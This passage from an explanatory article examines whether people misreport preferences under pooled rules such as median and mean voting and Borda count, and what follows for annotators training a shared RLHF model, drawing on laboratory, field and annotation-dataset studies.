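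The results for the median are more surprising, because more than 80% of votes were false even though the preferences were chosen so that honesty was an optimal reply to honest voting in 18 of the 20 roles. Most of the false votes left the voter no worse off. About 60% of all votes were best replies to honest voting by the others, because someone who is not in the middle can often change their report without changing the median. People whose preferences put them in a deciding position voted honestly more often, 42% of the time against 19% for the others when everyone knew the preferences. Some subjects said they had misreported to irritate the rest of the group.

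This weakens one advantage of strategyproof rules, which is that a designer can treat the reports as people's true preferences. A rule can remove any gain from lying and still leave many people with no reason to be accurate. The outcome may still be good, as the higher payoffs under the median suggest, but the reports could mislead a developer who later used them to check whether the model treats some group badly.

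The normalized median is not fully strategyproof either, because scaling the medians to fit the budget lets people gain by lying. In one of the experiment's cases, the five ideal splits were (20, 20, 60), (10, 65, 25), (10, 8, 82), (70, 10, 20) and (5, 10, 85). Honest reports give medians of 10, 10 and 60, which the rule scales up to 12.5, 12.5 and 75. If the first person instead reports (35, 35, 30), the medians are 10, 10 and 30, which scale up to that person's ideal of 20, 20 and 60.

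None of the subjects in this role found the lie, even when they knew everyone's preferences. Under the mean, too, people did worse when the best lie was harder to find. Overall, 36% of their votes matched the equilibrium Puppe and Rollmann identified, but only 11% did in the case where some people had to choose an extreme other than the one nearest their ideal. A developer should therefore worry most about lies that only exaggerate what a person already wants. These work under averaging, but many fail under the median.

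### A vote over real money

People exaggerated much less in a field experiment by the same researchers, *Participation in Voting over Budget Allocations. A Field Experiment* (Puppe and Rollmann, 2022). The researchers invited 510 students, in 30 groups of 17, to divide donations between a campus bicycle workshop and a campus garden. Each group had 100 euros to allocate, and half the groups used the mean while the other half used the median. Of the students invited, 140 voted.

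Under the mean, almost every voter who cared only about the outcome would have given all the money to one project. But votes were no more spread out than under the median, where exaggerating has little use. In a questionnaire, five of the 74 people who voted under the mean (7%) said their vote was untruthful, as did six of the 66 who voted under the median (9%). Four of the five under the mean had moved their vote in the direction that would help them, given what they believed about the result.

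These figures depend partly on people admitting that they misreported, and the researchers had no independent measure of what the students wanted. The similar spread of votes under the two rules supports the low figures, though 140 votes could be too few to reveal a modest difference.

Money is a more likely explanation for the students' honesty than a feeling of powerlessness or a lack of practice. The laboratory paid people according to how close the outcome was to their assigned ideal, while the students received nothing whichever project won. The students may also have considered it a lie to misstate their own wishes, but not to misreport a number assigned in a game. Powerlessness doesn't explain the honesty, because 81% of those voting under the mean overestimated the effect of their vote, by the researchers' classification. Lack of practice explains only part of it, because laboratory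 subjects were already voting falsely 79% of the time in their first round without information.

A one-time survey about an AI system that people rarely use probably resembles the campus vote, so most answers may be honest. Departments that repeatedly negotiate over a model they depend on are in a situation closer to the laboratory experiment, because the outcome affects them directly and they can learn from each new version. Neither experiment involved AI training, so these comparisons are only suggestive.

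### How many honest votes a lie is worth

Instead of lying, people who want more influence can persuade others who agree with them to take part. *How Many Votes Is a Lie Worth?* (Berker, Conitzer and colleagues, 2026) uses this honest alternative to measure how much incentive a voting rule gives people to lie. The measure, called the rule's *manipulation leverage*, is the number of extra copies of a voter's honest ballot it would take, in the worst case, to get that voter an outcome at least as good as their best lie would. It counts ballots, so it is not the same as the leverage discussed earlier.

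Under plurality voting, where the candidate with the most first choices wins, an honest voter may need extra ballots equal to about half the electorate to do as well as by lying. Suppose there are 101 voters. One prefers A to B and B to C, 50 others vote for B, and 50 vote for C, with ties going to C. C wins if the first voter honestly votes for A, but B wins if that voter switches to B. Extra copies of the honest ballot only add votes for A, so the voter would need 50 of them, enough to make A the winner, to do at least as well as by lying.

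The Borda count gives a candidate one point for each rival ranked below it. With $m$ candidates, adding $m-2$ copies of a voter's honest ballot helps that voter at least as much as any lie. Suppose a lie makes B win, and let C be any candidate the voter likes less than B. The honest ballot already gives B at least one point more than C, and no ballot can give B more than $m-1$ points more, so the lie improves B's position against C by at most $m-2$ points. Each added honest ballot improves it by at least one point, so $m-2$ of them improve it at least as much as the lie. With those ballots added, the winner is B or someone the voter likes better.

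| Rule | Honest votes that match the best lie, with $n$ voters and $m$ candidates | With 1,001 voters and 4 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | $m-2$ | 2 |
| Plurality | $(n-1)/2$, rounded up | 500 |
| Instant runoff | $n-1$ | 1,000 |

Instant runoff, also called the Hare method, eliminates candidates one at a time. Berker and colleagues prove that if a rule treats voters alike and lets every candidate win in some election, it can't guarantee a number below $m-2$ for electorates of every size. By this measure, no such rule improves on Borda.

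This result is relevant to RLHF because pooled training with unlimited data can rank responses by their Borda scores. If a few thousand people choose among four finished models under Borda, bringing in two like-minded people is at least as effective as lying. For a chatbot's open-ended responses, $m-2$ is huge, so the guarantee is weak. The measure also describes the worst case, not how often a voter could gain by lying or how much.

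A group that organizes a lie may also lose members who refuse to go along. Berker and colleagues point to Australian parties whose supporters punished them for issuing tactical instructions on how to rank the candidates. If a group loses enough members, it would have done better to ask for honest votes. The size of that loss matters more under plurality, where a successful lie can be worth hundreds of votes, than under a Borda count with few candidates.

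### Why inconsistent answers are not evidence of strategy

Data from real annotators contain many answers that can't all reflect stable preferences. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for nearly identical items that the same person had scored on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, a dataset of ratings of language models' answers, the two scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of such pairs. One annotator scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

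They also studied PluriHarms, in which people rate how harmful a prompt is. For pairs of prompts with the same meaning, the ratings differed by more than 15 points in 29% of comparisons. One person rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls 100 under one wording and 0 under another.

These inconsistencies affect what a developer would conclude about harm. In the small samples typical of RLHF, removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators also rated harm 13.2 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The abstract describes this gap as the shift caused by filtering, but if the halves supplied equal numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the average by only about 6.6 points.

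Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator had given clearly different scores to an identical item. They attributed 25 to the annotator having no real opinion and 14 to the annotator forming one on the spot. People without an opinion have nothing to exaggerate, so these findings suggest that fewer annotators have a motive to misreport than the theory assumes.

A person trying to steer a model would also have little reason to score a greeting 10 one day and 100 the next, because the two ratings would push the model in opposite directions. Exaggeration under the Bradley–Terry model instead makes answers too consistent. The lower harm ratings of inconsistent annotators don't show that they wanted a permissive model either, because random answers would lower the average if careful people tend to rate these prompts above the middle of the scale.

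Yet when most annotators answer erratically, strategic misreporting can go unnoticed, because a developer may mistake an exaggerating annotator's unusual consistency for care. Ghafouri and colleagues note that consistency checks cannot detect someone who interprets "helpful" in an unusual way but always applies the same interpretation. Such checks also cannot detect someone who consistently reports false preferences.

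Filtering annotators for consistency can even increase a strategic group's influence. Suppose 90 of 100 annotators honestly rate a prompt's harm at 50 on average, and the other ten coordinate to rate it 100. The average across all 100 is 55. If the filter removes 50 of the honest annotators, whose ratings also average 50, the average rises to 60, which doubles the group's effect from 5 points to 10.

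A consistency filter would miss some strategic annotators and flag some honest ones. People could look inconsistent if they exaggerate only on items they think matter, or if they change tactics after seeing a new version of the model. To identify misreporting, a developer needs to know what people would have said if they had no reason to influence the shared model.

### What a decisive field study would do

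Kleine Buening and colleagues gave proofs, Sun and colleagues ran tests on Llama-2, and Wojtowicz and colleagues measured welfare. None of them observed a labeler misreporting on purpose, so their work doesn't show how often this happens.

A decisive study would involve people who will use the model, such as the staff of several hospitals that share an assistant. Each person would first compare pairs of responses to train a personal version. Answering honestly is in their interest at this stage, because nobody else's preferences affect the result. Later, they would compare the same kinds of responses to train the shared assistant that they all have to use at work.

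The researchers would randomly assign people to shared assistants trained under different rules, including averaging, the worst-off objective and random dictatorship. They would explain the rule to only some groups, to separate the motive to misreport from the knowledge of how to do it. Several rounds of training would show whether people learn to exaggerate, as they did in the laboratory. Some groups should also be able to discuss their answers, because coordinated lies can have much larger effects than individual ones.

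Large exaggerations would be easy to detect. About 40 comparisons in each setting would usually be enough to show that a person with a true reward gap of 1 was claiming a gap of 3. Detecting smaller changes would require combining data from many people.

People might also answer more consistently for the shared assistant because they take the task more seriously. The random assignment of rules would help distinguish this from strategy. If people who understand the rules become more consistent under averaging but not under random dictatorship, they probably expect to gain by exaggerating. If they change by the same amount under every rule, extra care is a better explanation. The researchers could then use the preferences people reported for their personal assistants to measure how much any misreporting had reduced welfare, and whether a strategyproof rule would have reduced it less.
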